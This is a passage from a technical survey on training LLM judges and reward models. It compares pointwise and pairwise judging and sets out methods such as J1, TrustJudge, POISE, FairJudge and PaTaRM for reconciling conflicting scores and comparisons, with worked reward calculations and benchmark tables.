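The larger differences came from what the judge read. The next table shows results on PPE Correctness. The 32-billion-parameter judges, including the only multitask one, come from the ICLR poster for *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026). "Strict accuracy" counts a side-by-side verdict as right only if it is right in both orders, and counts tied separate scores as wrong. "Average accuracy" takes the mean over the two orders for side-by-side verdicts and gives half credit for tied separate scores.

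| Judge | How it judges | Strict accuracy | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, basic reward | Side by side | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| 8B pairwise, both-orders reward | Side by side | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | Separately | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B pairwise | Side by side | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| 70B pointwise | Separately | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| 32B pairwise | Side by side | 65.2 | 14.5 | 74.4 |
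| 32B pointwise | Separately | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| 32B multitask | Side by side | 67.0 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| 32B multitask | Separately | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

The both-orders reward made the 8B judge more consistent, as intended. It cut reversed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% of pairs, but average accuracy barely changed.

Most of the pointwise judges' clear advantage on the strict measure, which Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise, comes from how that measure treats indecision. Separate scores can't depend on the order of the responses, and exact ties are less common than reversed verdicts. With half credit for ties, the two formats are within 1.5 points of each other at every size. This is still encouraging, because the pointwise judges lost almost nothing by never seeing the two responses together. It suggests that reinforcement learning on comparisons can make up for most of the disadvantage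 of seeing one response at a time, at least where one answer is right and the other is wrong.

Scoring responses separately did worse on matters of taste, which another part of PPE tests using human choices between chatbot answers. There the 70B pointwise judge agreed with people in 50.6% of cases, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. When the pointwise judge scored each response 32 times and the team averaged the scores, agreement rose to 65.1%, though that many evaluations take a lot of compute. Averages of 32 scores rarely tie, so ties probably explain much of the low first figure.

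The multitask judge was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as the others. When judging side by side, its average accuracy was about 2 points higher than the pairwise judge's, but it also reversed its verdict more often (17.0% of pairs against 14.5%). When scoring responses separately, its strict accuracy was 1.3 points higher than the pointwise judge's, but it also scored more pairs in the wrong order (18.9% against 17.7%). It gave fewer ties, and only about half of the extra decisions were correct. In this experiment, joint training therefore helped almost entirely with comparing.

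This differs from Kim and colleagues' result, in which joint training made the judge worse at scoring and barely changed its performance at comparing. Meta's judge started from a newer base model, learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and used the same pairs and the same kind of reward for both tasks. Any of these differences could matter, but no experiment shows which prevented the loss in scoring, so a developer who plans to train jointly should also train a judge on each format alone and compare the results.

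Joint training can also include a third task, judging longer lists of responses. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes single responses, pairs and longer lists in one training run of about 26,000 examples. One of its 8-billion-parameter judges reaches 81.4% on RewardBench when it scores each response separately.

### What J1's scores mean

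J1's reward for scores depends only on their order. A judge that gives 9.1 to the better response and 9.0 to the worse one gets the same reward as a judge that gives 9 and 2. Adding three points to every score on one prompt would not change the reward either, as long as the scores stayed within the scale. The training therefore narrows the input gap but not the scale gap. A score of 7 may still mean roughly the same thing on different prompts, because the base model already associates 7 out of 10 with a certain level of quality, but the reward does not require it.

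The scores also depend on whether the judge sees a response alone or beside another. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the 8B pairwise judge mostly gave a few particular scores and left larger gaps between good and bad responses than the pointwise judge, which used more of the scale. A multitask judge could therefore give the same response a 4 beside a strong response and a 6 alone. A developer who filters data by a threshold should choose it using scores produced in the same format as those being filtered.

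### Two scores and a ranking in one output

A third design has the judge give scores and a comparison together and rewards it for both. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a complete reward of this kind in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a technical report from the Indian company Gnani.AI that is mainly about a language model for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased branch of that work, they used the judge to train the model on open-ended requests that no program can check.

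The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, and then gives a helpfulness score to each and a ranking that shows which is better and by how much. The reward adds four terms:

4 if the ranking favours the right response
− 1.2 × H₁.₅(r̂ − r)
− 0.6 × [H₁(ĥ₁ − h₁) + H₁(ĥ₂ − h₂)]
− 0.5 if the scores and the ranking disagree

Here r is the labelled ranking, h₁ and h₂ are the labelled scores, and a hat marks the judge's own value. H is the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for errors up to δ (the subscript on H) and grows only linearly beyond that, as δ × (|error| − δ/2). The total is clipped to the range from −6 to 4, and an output with no readable verdict gets −8.

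Suppose a user asks in Hindi how to renew a passport. Response 1 lists all the steps, and Response 2 leaves out two of them. The labels are 4 and 2 for helpfulness, and +2 for the ranking, meaning that Response 1 is better by two steps. This example assumes that scores run from 1 to 5 and rankings from −3 to +3 without a zero. Six rollouts would earn these rewards:

| Scores given | Ranking given | Right response | Ranking error | Score errors | Disagreement | Reward |
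|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 5 and 2 | +1 | 4 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | 3.10 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | 4 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −0.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 0 | −4.05 | −1.20 | 0 | −5.25 |
| 2 and 4 | −2 | 0 | −5.85 | −1.80 | 0 | −6.00 (clipped from −7.65) |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | – | – | – | – | −8.00 |

The third and fourth rollouts give the same two scores, which are in the wrong order. The third correctly ranks Response 1 higher, which contradicts its scores, while the fourth gives the wrong ranking to match its scores. The third still receives almost 7 points more. The penalty for disagreement therefore encourages consistency only mildly, and a judge can't increase its reward by changing a correct ranking to match mistaken scores.

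The calibration terms (the ranking and score errors) matter most when every rollout in a group picks the same side, which happened in 78% of the groups. The judge would learn nothing from those groups if the reward were just 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With the calibration terms, a group made up of the first three rollouts in the table would have an average reward of 2.93. GRPO would then make the first rollout more likely (+1.07), change the second very little (+0.17) and make the third less likely (−1.23), although all three chose the right response.

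Raj and colleagues left out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation because dividing would turn tiny differences in calibration into full-sized updates. Two rollouts with rewards of 4.0 and 3.9 would then produce updates as large as two with rewards of 4 and −6.

A final adjustment to the reward discourages the judge from overusing some rankings. During training, the distance between the distributions of the judge's rankings and the labels fell from 0.327 to 0.083 (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap), and accuracy did not fall. By the end, most of the improvement was in calibration rather than in picking winners.

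### The labels and results of the Indic-first judge

Training used 262,834 examples, which included each pair in both orders, and 72.4% came from a new dataset in Indian languages. For that dataset, two language models each answered the same prompt. Google's Gemini Flash then rated the preference between the answers on a seven-point scale, labelling 98,327 of the 98,744 pairs.

A seven-point preference supplies a target for the ranking but not for the two scores. A preference of +2 fits helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 just as well as 3 and 1. Raj and colleagues don't explain where the target scores came from, so anyone who copies the method needs to find a source for them. The cheapest option is probably to have the same AI teacher give the scores in the same call, since it has to read both responses anyway.

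In 12% of all pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response even though both had the same helpfulness score. For such a pair, the most accurate output would be two equal scores and a slight preference. It is not specified whether the reward treats this as a disagreement between the scores and the preference, and a developer should make sure that it doesn't.

The judge has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time, and scored 90.8% on RM-Bench. Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, a generative judge with 235 billion parameters, scored 87.3%. Most of the difference came from the hard level (86.4% against 77.4%). This is a strong result for a small judge, but it doesn't show that the combined reward caused the improvement. The two judges have different base models and training data, and the comparison includes neither the untrained base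 model nor a version trained on the ranking alone. RM-Bench also tests only whether a judge picks the better response, not whether its scores are accurate.

Length limits can distort the results of any judge that writes an evaluation before giving a verdict. On a subset of JudgeBench, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.7% when evaluations were limited to 4,096 tokens, because some were cut off before the verdict.

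This judge gives each response its own score but, like any pairwise judge, needs two responses as input. When Raj and colleagues used it to train a policy, they had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt and arranged them in a ring, and the judge compared each answer only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 for all pairs, and each answer appears once in first place and once in second, which cancels position bias.

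The resulting policy gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. But it lost between 24 and 38 points on tasks that ask for a short phrase from a text, because the judge had rewarded a conversational style and the policy had learned to wrap the phrase in a sentence. Accurate scores and rankings would not prevent this, because the problem was the style the labels rewarded, not the form of the judge's output.

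### RewardAnything and Selene Mini

RewardAnything extends the combination of scores and comparisons from pairs to lists of responses, and it judges each list by a written principle, such as a preference for plain language. Its labels also include both a score from 1 to 5 for each response and a ranking of the list. Yu and colleagues collected these from four AI models, then looked for an order that at least three supported. This produced about 4,000 training lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

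Jian and colleagues are right to call this hybrid if the word refers to labels, because the reward depends on both the scores and the ranking. The word fits less well if it refers to judging formats, because the training examples are lists and don't teach the judge to score a single response on its own. Collecting rankings as well as scores adds little to the annotation bill, because each AI model gave both for the same list. The larger expense is having four models label everything, which a developer would pay for even with scores alone.

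In tests with parts of the method removed, training on lists mattered more than the details of the reward. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, the full judge ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. Converting the training lists into pairs lowered this to 73.2%. Replacing the graded reward for accuracy with one given only for exact matches lowered it to 78.2%, and removing the reward for a well-formed output lowered it to 78.5%. This last reward also checks that the scores and the ranking agree, but the effect of that check alone is unknown because the test removed the whole reward. The benchmark consists of ranked lists, which favours a judge trained on lists.

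Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of the labelled outputs caused the largest drop, to 62.3%, which is below the untrained base model's 71.3%. This is another reason not to assume that Kim and colleagues' results for joint training, which also relied on imitation, apply to judges trained by reinforcement learning.

Atla's 8-billion-parameter Selene Mini is the remaining hybrid judge on Jian and colleagues' list. Atla trained it on scoring, classification and comparison tasks together, so it belongs with the jointly trained models.

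### Choosing a method

The methods need different labels, and they don't all produce a judge that can score a single response.

| Method | Labels needed | Written evaluations to imitate | Practises scoring one response alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, as in Prometheus 2 | Scores, with comparisons made from them | Yes, for both tasks | Yes |
| Joint training by imitation | The same | Yes, for both tasks | Yes |
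| Joint reinforcement learning, as in J1 | Comparisons only | No | Yes |
| Two scores and a ranking, as in the Indic-first judge | A graded comparison and two scores for each pair | No | No |
| Scores and a ranking for a list, as in RewardAnything | Scores and a ranking for each list | No | No |

Merging is the obvious first step for a developer who already has a scoring judge and a comparing judge built on the same base model, because it needs no new labels or further training. If those judges don't exist yet, the written evaluations are the main expense. Kim and colleagues needed 200,000 new ones for the comparisons alone.

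A developer who has only comparisons can use J1's multitask method. Its scores can rank answers to the same prompt, but using them with a fixed threshold is risky because the reward never ties them to a scale. With a few thousand score labels, the developer could check the scale and, if it is off, add a calibration term like the one in the Indic-first reward.

A combined output makes the fullest use of data in which the same responses have both scores and a graded comparison, such as the about 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. If the judge will later have to score single responses, its training should also include some responses shown alone. The dataset already has scores for these, so including them requires more computation but no new annotation.

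## Resolving contradictions between scores and comparisons

When the same responses have both scores and a comparison, some of the labels will contradict each other. In an example from *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers, both of which left out the phrase "all around the globe". Scoring them separately, the model gave one a 6 for losing an important detail and the other an 8 because the same omission didn't affect the core meaning. When it compared the two directly, it called them a tie. A reward model trained on all three labels gets incompatible targets for the gap between the versions, 2 from the scores and 0 from the comparison.

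### Why the labels disagree

Some contradictions come from coarse scales, which give two responses the same score even when a comparison could separate them. AI judges make this worse by using only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges often gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less. When a judge scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common score for that response. If two responses are usually a point or less apart, a one-point change in either score can produce a tie or reverse their order.

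Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because judges pick winners when neither response is better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues asked four open models whether responses followed formatting instructions. Each pair contained a response and a restyled version of it, both of which followed every instruction. The models gave the two responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models scored paired answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners in direct comparisons, but the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

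Position bias adds to the problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the responses in 1,120 pairs. The verdict changed for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and for 76.2% with Llama3-8B. Developers commonly run the judge on both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ, but that tie contradicts the scores if they are unequal.

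A judge may also apply different criteria each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the missing phrase. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced reversals between the two orders by 16.1%, so changing criteria explain part of the problem but probably not most of it.

Finally, comparisons can contradict one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can match all three verdicts. Such cycles seem to be rare. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found almost none when six small models compared school texts and student essays. Contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie, were much more common, affecting 4% to 29% of all groups of three. These ties can be reasonable, since a judge that can't detect differences smaller than half a point would give these verdicts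 on answers worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8.

### How often they disagree

The rate of conflict depends heavily on how a study treats ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict broadly, counting a pair if the lower-scored response wins, if the scores are equal but one response wins, or if the scores differ but the comparison is a tie. With responses scored from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of 10,800 pairs, and GPT-4o's on 28.0%.

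By the same definition, scores and comparisons conflict for at least 19% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, even though the same people gave both. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, where separate groups of workers gave the scores and the comparisons, 59% of pairs conflict, mostly because the two responses tied in one format but not the other.

Newer models' scores and comparisons also contradict each other, especially on similar answers. Feng and colleagues measured how often the higher-scored answer also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, this was 77.7% when the answers came from six models of differing ability and 41.5% when one model wrote them all. The other twelve judges had lower rates than GPT-5-Chat on the second set, down to 20.2%. If scores and comparisons were unrelated and never produced ties, they would agree about half the time, so ties probably explain much of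 the low agreement on the second set. That set is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the judge evaluates many answers from a single policy.

### TrustJudge: averaging over the judge's uncertainty

TrustJudge changes how a developer reads the judge's output and needs no further training. A judge that writes "3" has assigned a probability to every possible score, and TrustJudge uses the average:

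score = Σ s × P(s)

In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a 4. The usual method records the most likely score, 3, while averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives 3.38. A second response with a 90% probability of a 3 and 10% of a 4 would also get a 3 by the usual method but 3.10 by averaging, so the two responses would no longer tie. TrustJudge also has the judge score responses out of 100, then converts those scores back to the original scale.

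The arithmetic is worth checking before using these scores with a fixed threshold. The printed formula applies an exponential to the probabilities before normalising them, which would turn 3.38 into 3.07 and pull all scores toward the middle of the scale. Its conversion to a five-point scale also turns 100 into about 4 instead of 5. These problems have little effect on the order of the responses. Dividing each probability by the sum of all the probabilities and mapping both ends of the scale correctly avoids both problems.

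For comparisons, TrustJudge has the judge assess the two responses in both orders, adds up each outcome's probabilities, and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the judge's probabilities are 0.55 for A winning, 0.35 for B and 0.10 for a tie in the first order, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 in the second. The two verdicts differ, so the usual method records a tie. The totals are 0.85 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so TrustJudge picks B.

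| Judge | Conflicts between formats | Groups of four with contradictory comparisons | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Some of this improvement is automatic because fractional scores rarely tie. Pairs that used to have equal scores now have an order, and even a random order would put the winner first half the time. The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the correct label names a winner.

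There is some evidence that the finer scores help in training. Wang, Song and colleagues used a judge's scores to choose training pairs for two small language models. Replacing five-point scores with averaged 100-point scores raised one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares answers, from 19.1% to 20.5%, and the other's from 16.8% to 18.5%.

### TrustRoboReward: moving the scores before training

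*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) repairs the labels before training a reward model to judge videos of robots. GPT-5-mini scored how well each robot had completed its task, scored answers to questions about the videos, and compared the same items in pairs, which produced 181,692 training examples. In 20.15% of the pairs, the item with the lower score won. This figure excludes ties. Applying TrustJudge to the same data left 20.46% of pairs reversed, which supports the suspicion that averaging mainly resolves ties.

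Differences between the two prompts help explain the reversals. For answers about a video, accuracy and coverage count together under the scoring prompt, while under the comparison prompt accuracy comes first and coverage matters only between equally accurate answers. A thorough answer with one mistake could therefore score higher than a short, accurate one but lose to it in a comparison.

The repair method, POISE, treats the comparisons as correct. It lines up the responses from worst to best according to the comparisons, then finds the new scores that minimise

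Σ (new score − old score)²

while never decreasing along the line. This is isotonic regression, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from 1955, solves it in one pass. Suppose the comparisons order three responses C, B, A from worst to best, and their scores on a ten-point scale are 4, 7 and 6. The algorithm keeps C's 4 and B's 7, because they are in the right order. A's 6 is too low, so it pools A with B and gives both their average, 6.5. This is still above C's 4, so it stops.

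| Repair | C | B | A | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the scores of B and A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Lower B to A's score | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Pool B and A | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Pooling two scores can create a new contradiction with an earlier score. If A had scored 0, the average for B and A would be 3.5, which is below C's 4, so the algorithm would pool all three at 3.67.

TrustRoboReward needs whole-number scores and rounds halves up, so B and A would both become 7. This removes the reversal, but TrustJudge's definition would still count the pair as a conflict because A won the comparison and only ties with B on score. TrustRoboReward's reduction "from 20.15% to 0%" therefore counts only reversals, and ties like this one can remain. The rounding also raises the average score, which pooling alone leaves unchanged.

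Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, before rounding, the repaired scores are at least as close to the true scores as the originals, and closer if there was a reversal. If the true scores in the example were 4, 6 and 7, pooling would reduce the total squared error from 2 to 0.5. The proof assumes every comparison agrees with the true scores.

### Partial orders and cycles

Comparisons don't always rank every response. Suppose A and B both beat C, but nobody compared A with B. POISE requires a full ranking, so it picks one that fits the known comparisons. If it picks C, B, A, from worst to best, it pools B's 7 and A's 6 although no comparison contradicted them. If it picks C, A, B, it changes nothing. The published algorithm passes the original scores to the ordering step, which suggests that it uses them to avoid needless changes, but the paper doesn't give the rule. A developer can avoid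 the problem by constraining only the pairs that a judge compared. This requires a slightly more general solver, which is easy to run on groups of three.

Cycles are harder to resolve. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only three equal scores avoid contradicting a comparison, so the repair would give all three responses 5.67 and erase the differences between them. In POISE, experts relabelled cycles instead. Fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle, and no group had more than three items. Larger groups contain many more sets of three, so cycles would probably be more common and relabelling more expensive.

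### What the repair added

POISE changed 5,945 of the 90,144 scores, or about 6.6%. That is low if a fifth of the pairs were reversed, because correcting a reversed pair changes at least one score, though some scores may belong to items without a comparison. GPT-5-mini had also written an explanation for each score, and the explanations for the changed scores no longer matched them. So the team left the changed scores out of the first stage of training, in which the model imitates the explanations, and used them only in a later reinforcement-learning stage.

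The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,030 human-labeled test examples. The scoring measure is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the largest possible error.

| Treatment of conflicting labels | Scoring | Comparing | Agreement between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| Conflicting scores dropped | 72.5 | 80.7 | 67.1 |
| Conflicting scores repaired | 74.5 | 81.4 | 71.9 |
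| Scores and comparisons repaired | 75.0 | 80.0 | 69.8 |

Repairing the scores improved agreement between the formats by 7.1 points, but the gain in accuracy was small. Scoring improved from 73.2 to 74.5, which reduces the average error by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

Even these gains may not come from repairing the scores. The models in the last two rows had a reinforcement-learning stage that the first two lacked, and the team never ran that stage with the unrepaired scores. Extra training on a few thousand examples might have helped even if the team had not changed their labels. In the ablation, dropping the conflicting scores did improve agreement by 2.3 points without any reinforcement learning, but it lowered accuracy by about half a point.

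The two repairs can also be combined, since one changes the training labels and the other changes how the output is read. Applying TrustJudge to the trained model's output raised overall accuracy from 78.0 to 78.6 but lowered agreement between formats from 71.9 to 68.8. Using TrustJudge to produce the training labels lowered both accuracy and agreement.

### FairJudge: rewarding agreement during training

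FairJudge aims to make the judge itself more consistent. Yang, Feng and colleagues first train it to imitate written judgments and then to ignore features such as length and position. In a final stage of GRPO, the judge practises both formats and earns these rewards:

Comparison: 2 if the verdict matches the order of the reference scores, otherwise 0

Score: max(0, 2 − |judge's score − reference score|)

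When the judge gives only a short verdict without reasoning, it earns 2 for an exact match with the reference.

The paper calls this a consistency reward, but the formula never compares the judge's scores with its own verdict. It compares each of them with the reference scores. Suppose the references are 8 for A and 7 for B:

| Judge | Scores for A and B | Verdict | Reward for the scores | Reward for the verdict |
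|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 and 7 | A | 2 + 2 | 2 |
| Self-contradictory | 7 and 8 | A | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Consistent but harsh | 6 and 5 | A | 0 + 0 | 2 |

The judge that contradicts itself gets a higher reward than the one that is consistent but two points too strict. Raj and colleagues, by contrast, penalize contradictions directly in their Indic-first judge, subtracting 0.5 when the scores and the ranking disagree. But a reward for agreement alone would be easy to exploit, because a judge could give every response a 5 and call every pair a tie. The reward must therefore also depend on reference labels.

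After training, the 8-billion-parameter FairJudge gave consistent judgments across formats on 65.5% of the paper's own test set. Its base model scored 60.6% without that training, and the seven other models scored between 46.0% and 54.2%. Training therefore added 4.9 points, and the rest of FairJudge's lead over those seven came from the choice of base model. The paper doesn't report cross-format consistency for a version without the GRPO stage, so that stage's contribution is unclear. Removing it lowered agreement with human labels on another test from 76.8% to 74.5%.

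### Whether comparisons deserve more trust

TrustRoboReward assumes the comparisons are right and changes the scores to fit them. FairJudge does the opposite and uses the scores to determine the correct winner. If two reference scores are equal, FairJudge's judge must declare a tie to earn the reward, so it learns to ignore differences too small for the scale to show.

Some evidence supports trusting comparisons over scores. On 1,000 robot examples with human ratings, the TrustRoboReward model's comparisons correlated with human preferences at 0.55, against 0.42 for its scores. The lawyers in JudgmentBench also identified the better document more often by comparing than by scoring.

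However, style biases comparisons more than scores. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared responses, but in only 9% when they scored them. The rewriting may have improved some responses, and the scores may have flipped less because they are less sensitive to differences of any kind. Still, a developer whose policy is learning to sound confident has reason to be wary of favoring comparisons when they conflict with scores.

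People's comparisons are also unreliable when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to different graduate students in opposite orders, and the students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones.

Even a label that is usually right can often be wrong when the comparison and the scores contradict each other. GPT-5-mini's comparisons matched the human labels about 82% of the time in TrustRoboReward's tests. If its scores implied the right order 75% of the time, the two kinds of error were independent, and there were no ties, the comparison alone would be right in 0.82 × 0.25 = 20.5% of pairs, and the scores alone in 0.18 × 0.75 = 13.5%. The comparison would be right in only 60% of the contradictions, so a repair that always trusts it would make the order worse, or at least less clear, in the other 40%.

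### When to drop a label

A wrong comparison does more damage when the scores it contradicts are further apart. Pooling correct scores of 7 and 6 at their average puts each off by half a point, while pooling correct scores of 9 and 2 puts each off by 3.5 points. POISE treats both cases the same way, although a seven-point gap is evidence that the comparison may be wrong. It would be safer to pool small reversals and relabel or drop large ones, with the cutoff chosen on a sample that people have checked.

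Brocai and Becker's analysis supports spending the relabelling budget on pairs with a large gap in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly that gap, so a reversed verdict between responses of nearly equal quality is weak evidence about either one. In their tests, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the responses were swapped for 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Across all the judges and both datasets, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on close pairs did not (0.25, not statistically significant).

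If the result of a comparison changes with the order of the responses, it is better to drop the comparison than to use it to adjust a score. The same applies to comparisons that form a cycle, if relabeling them is too expensive. If the labels conflict because the prompts asked about different things, both may be correct, and their average may be wrong by both standards. The developer should then align the prompts and collect the labels again, or train a separate output for each criterion.

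Dropping the conflicting pairs mostly removes close ones, so the reward model gets less training on the similar answers it has to rank during reinforcement learning.

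## Training a scoring judge from comparisons alone

A developer who has only comparisons may not need to collect scores. J1's pointwise version learns from comparisons how to score single responses. PaTaRM, from October 2025, extends this idea by having the judge evaluate each response several times and using the average scores to decide which evaluations to reward.

### PaTaRM's reward

The judge reads one response at a time and writes several evaluations of it, each ending in a score out of 10. Jian and colleagues then average the scores separately for the chosen response and the rejected one. An evaluation of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an evaluation of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the chosen response's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. Badly formatted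 evaluations lose 0.5 or 1.

Suppose the judge gives the chosen response 9, 7, 6 and 6, which average 7, and the rejected response 5, 6, 8 and 5, which average 6.

| Response | Score | Other response's average | Margin | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | +0.75 |
| Chosen | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.55 |
| Chosen | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Chosen | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
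| Rejected | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.30 |
| Rejected | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.30 |
| Rejected | 8 | 7 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Rejected | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.30 |

The last column assumes that GRPO treats the four evaluations of each response as one group, and it leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the evaluation that gave the chosen response a 9 and lowers the probability of the one that gave the rejected response an 8.

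Adding 1 to every score raises the averages to 8 and 7 but leaves all the margins and rewards unchanged. As with J1, the comparisons therefore don't determine the scale. The judge's earlier training keeps the scale from shifting, as do its instructions, which describe the answers that deserve an 8 or a 3.

The judge's scale shifted during training. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score for chosen responses fell from 7.77 to 5.91 and then rose to 6.66, while its average for rejected responses fell from 4.54 to 2.04. Jian and colleagues report these figures to show that the judge doesn't widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses by inflating its scores. The shift also makes a fixed threshold unsafe, because a typical chosen response would have passed a cutoff of 7 at the start of training but failed it at the end.

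### Criteria for each response

Before scoring, the judge writes out criteria. Each type of task has one or two fixed criteria, such as usefulness for chat or correctness and logic for maths, and the judge adds a few of its own. On RewardBench, judges reached 81.4% with both kinds, 81.2% with only their own criteria and 80.4% with only the fixed ones. The difference between the first two figures could be noise, since repeated runs of the final 8B judge varied by about 0.3 points.

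Because the judge writes its criteria after reading the response, it can judge two answers to the same prompt on different criteria. In the showerhead example, it marked the brush method down to 4 for comprehensiveness, a criterion it had not applied to the vinegar soak. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *CE-RM* by having the judge write one list of criteria from the prompt alone and use it for every answer. When they tried this with Qwen3-Max, a large model they had not trained, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.0% on RM-Bench, which has six answers per prompt, but only from 90.3% to 90.6% on RewardBench, which has two.

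### Scores from an AI teacher

PaTaRM needs no human score labels, but it does use scores from another model. Before reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on evaluations and scores that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written for 17,817 pairs, or about 35,600 responses. They kept only pairs in which Qwen had scored the chosen response more than 2 points above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then used another 20,853 pairs without score labels.

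Strictly speaking, PaTaRM is therefore a staged form of hybrid supervision in which an AI teacher supplies the scores. It avoids the cost of having people rate responses. The judge may inherit the teacher's standard for a 7, and the later comparisons can't correct that standard if it is wrong.

### Results on the same comparisons

Jian and colleagues also trained scalar Bradley-Terry models on the same pairs, starting from the same base models.

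| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The Bradley-Terry models did better on RewardBench and much worse on RM-Bench. Most of the difference on RM-Bench comes from the hard level, where the wrong answer is more polished. The 8B Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead on the easy level (84.6% against 82.8%), which suggests that it learned to reward style.

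PaTaRM's lead on RM-Bench isn't due only to its reward rule. The untrained models also beat the Bradley-Terry models on the hard level, so writing an evaluation before scoring probably reduces the influence of style on the score. PaTaRM and the Bradley-Terry models were trained on the same comparisons, but PaTaRM also learned from the teacher's evaluations, which a scalar model can't use.

In a second matched test, this time without a teacher, *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar reward but applies reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary language model. Its 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on about 21,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, scored 79.6% on RM-Bench and 74.6% on JudgeBench. A Bradley-Terry model with the same base and data scored 74.3% and 68.9%. A generative judge trained to compare the responses side by side did better than the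 scoring judge on RM-Bench (84.3%) but worse on JudgeBench (71.1%).

### Best-of-8 and policy training

To test whether better benchmark accuracy leads to better answers, Jian and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from two language models and had each 8B reward model pick one. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of picks that GPT-4.1 preferred to an answer from GPT-4.1-nano. InfoBench breaks each instruction into yes-or-no requirements and gives the percentage met. IFEval again gives the percentage of prompts whose instructions the answer met.

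| Answers from | Test | Random pick | Bradley-Terry | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
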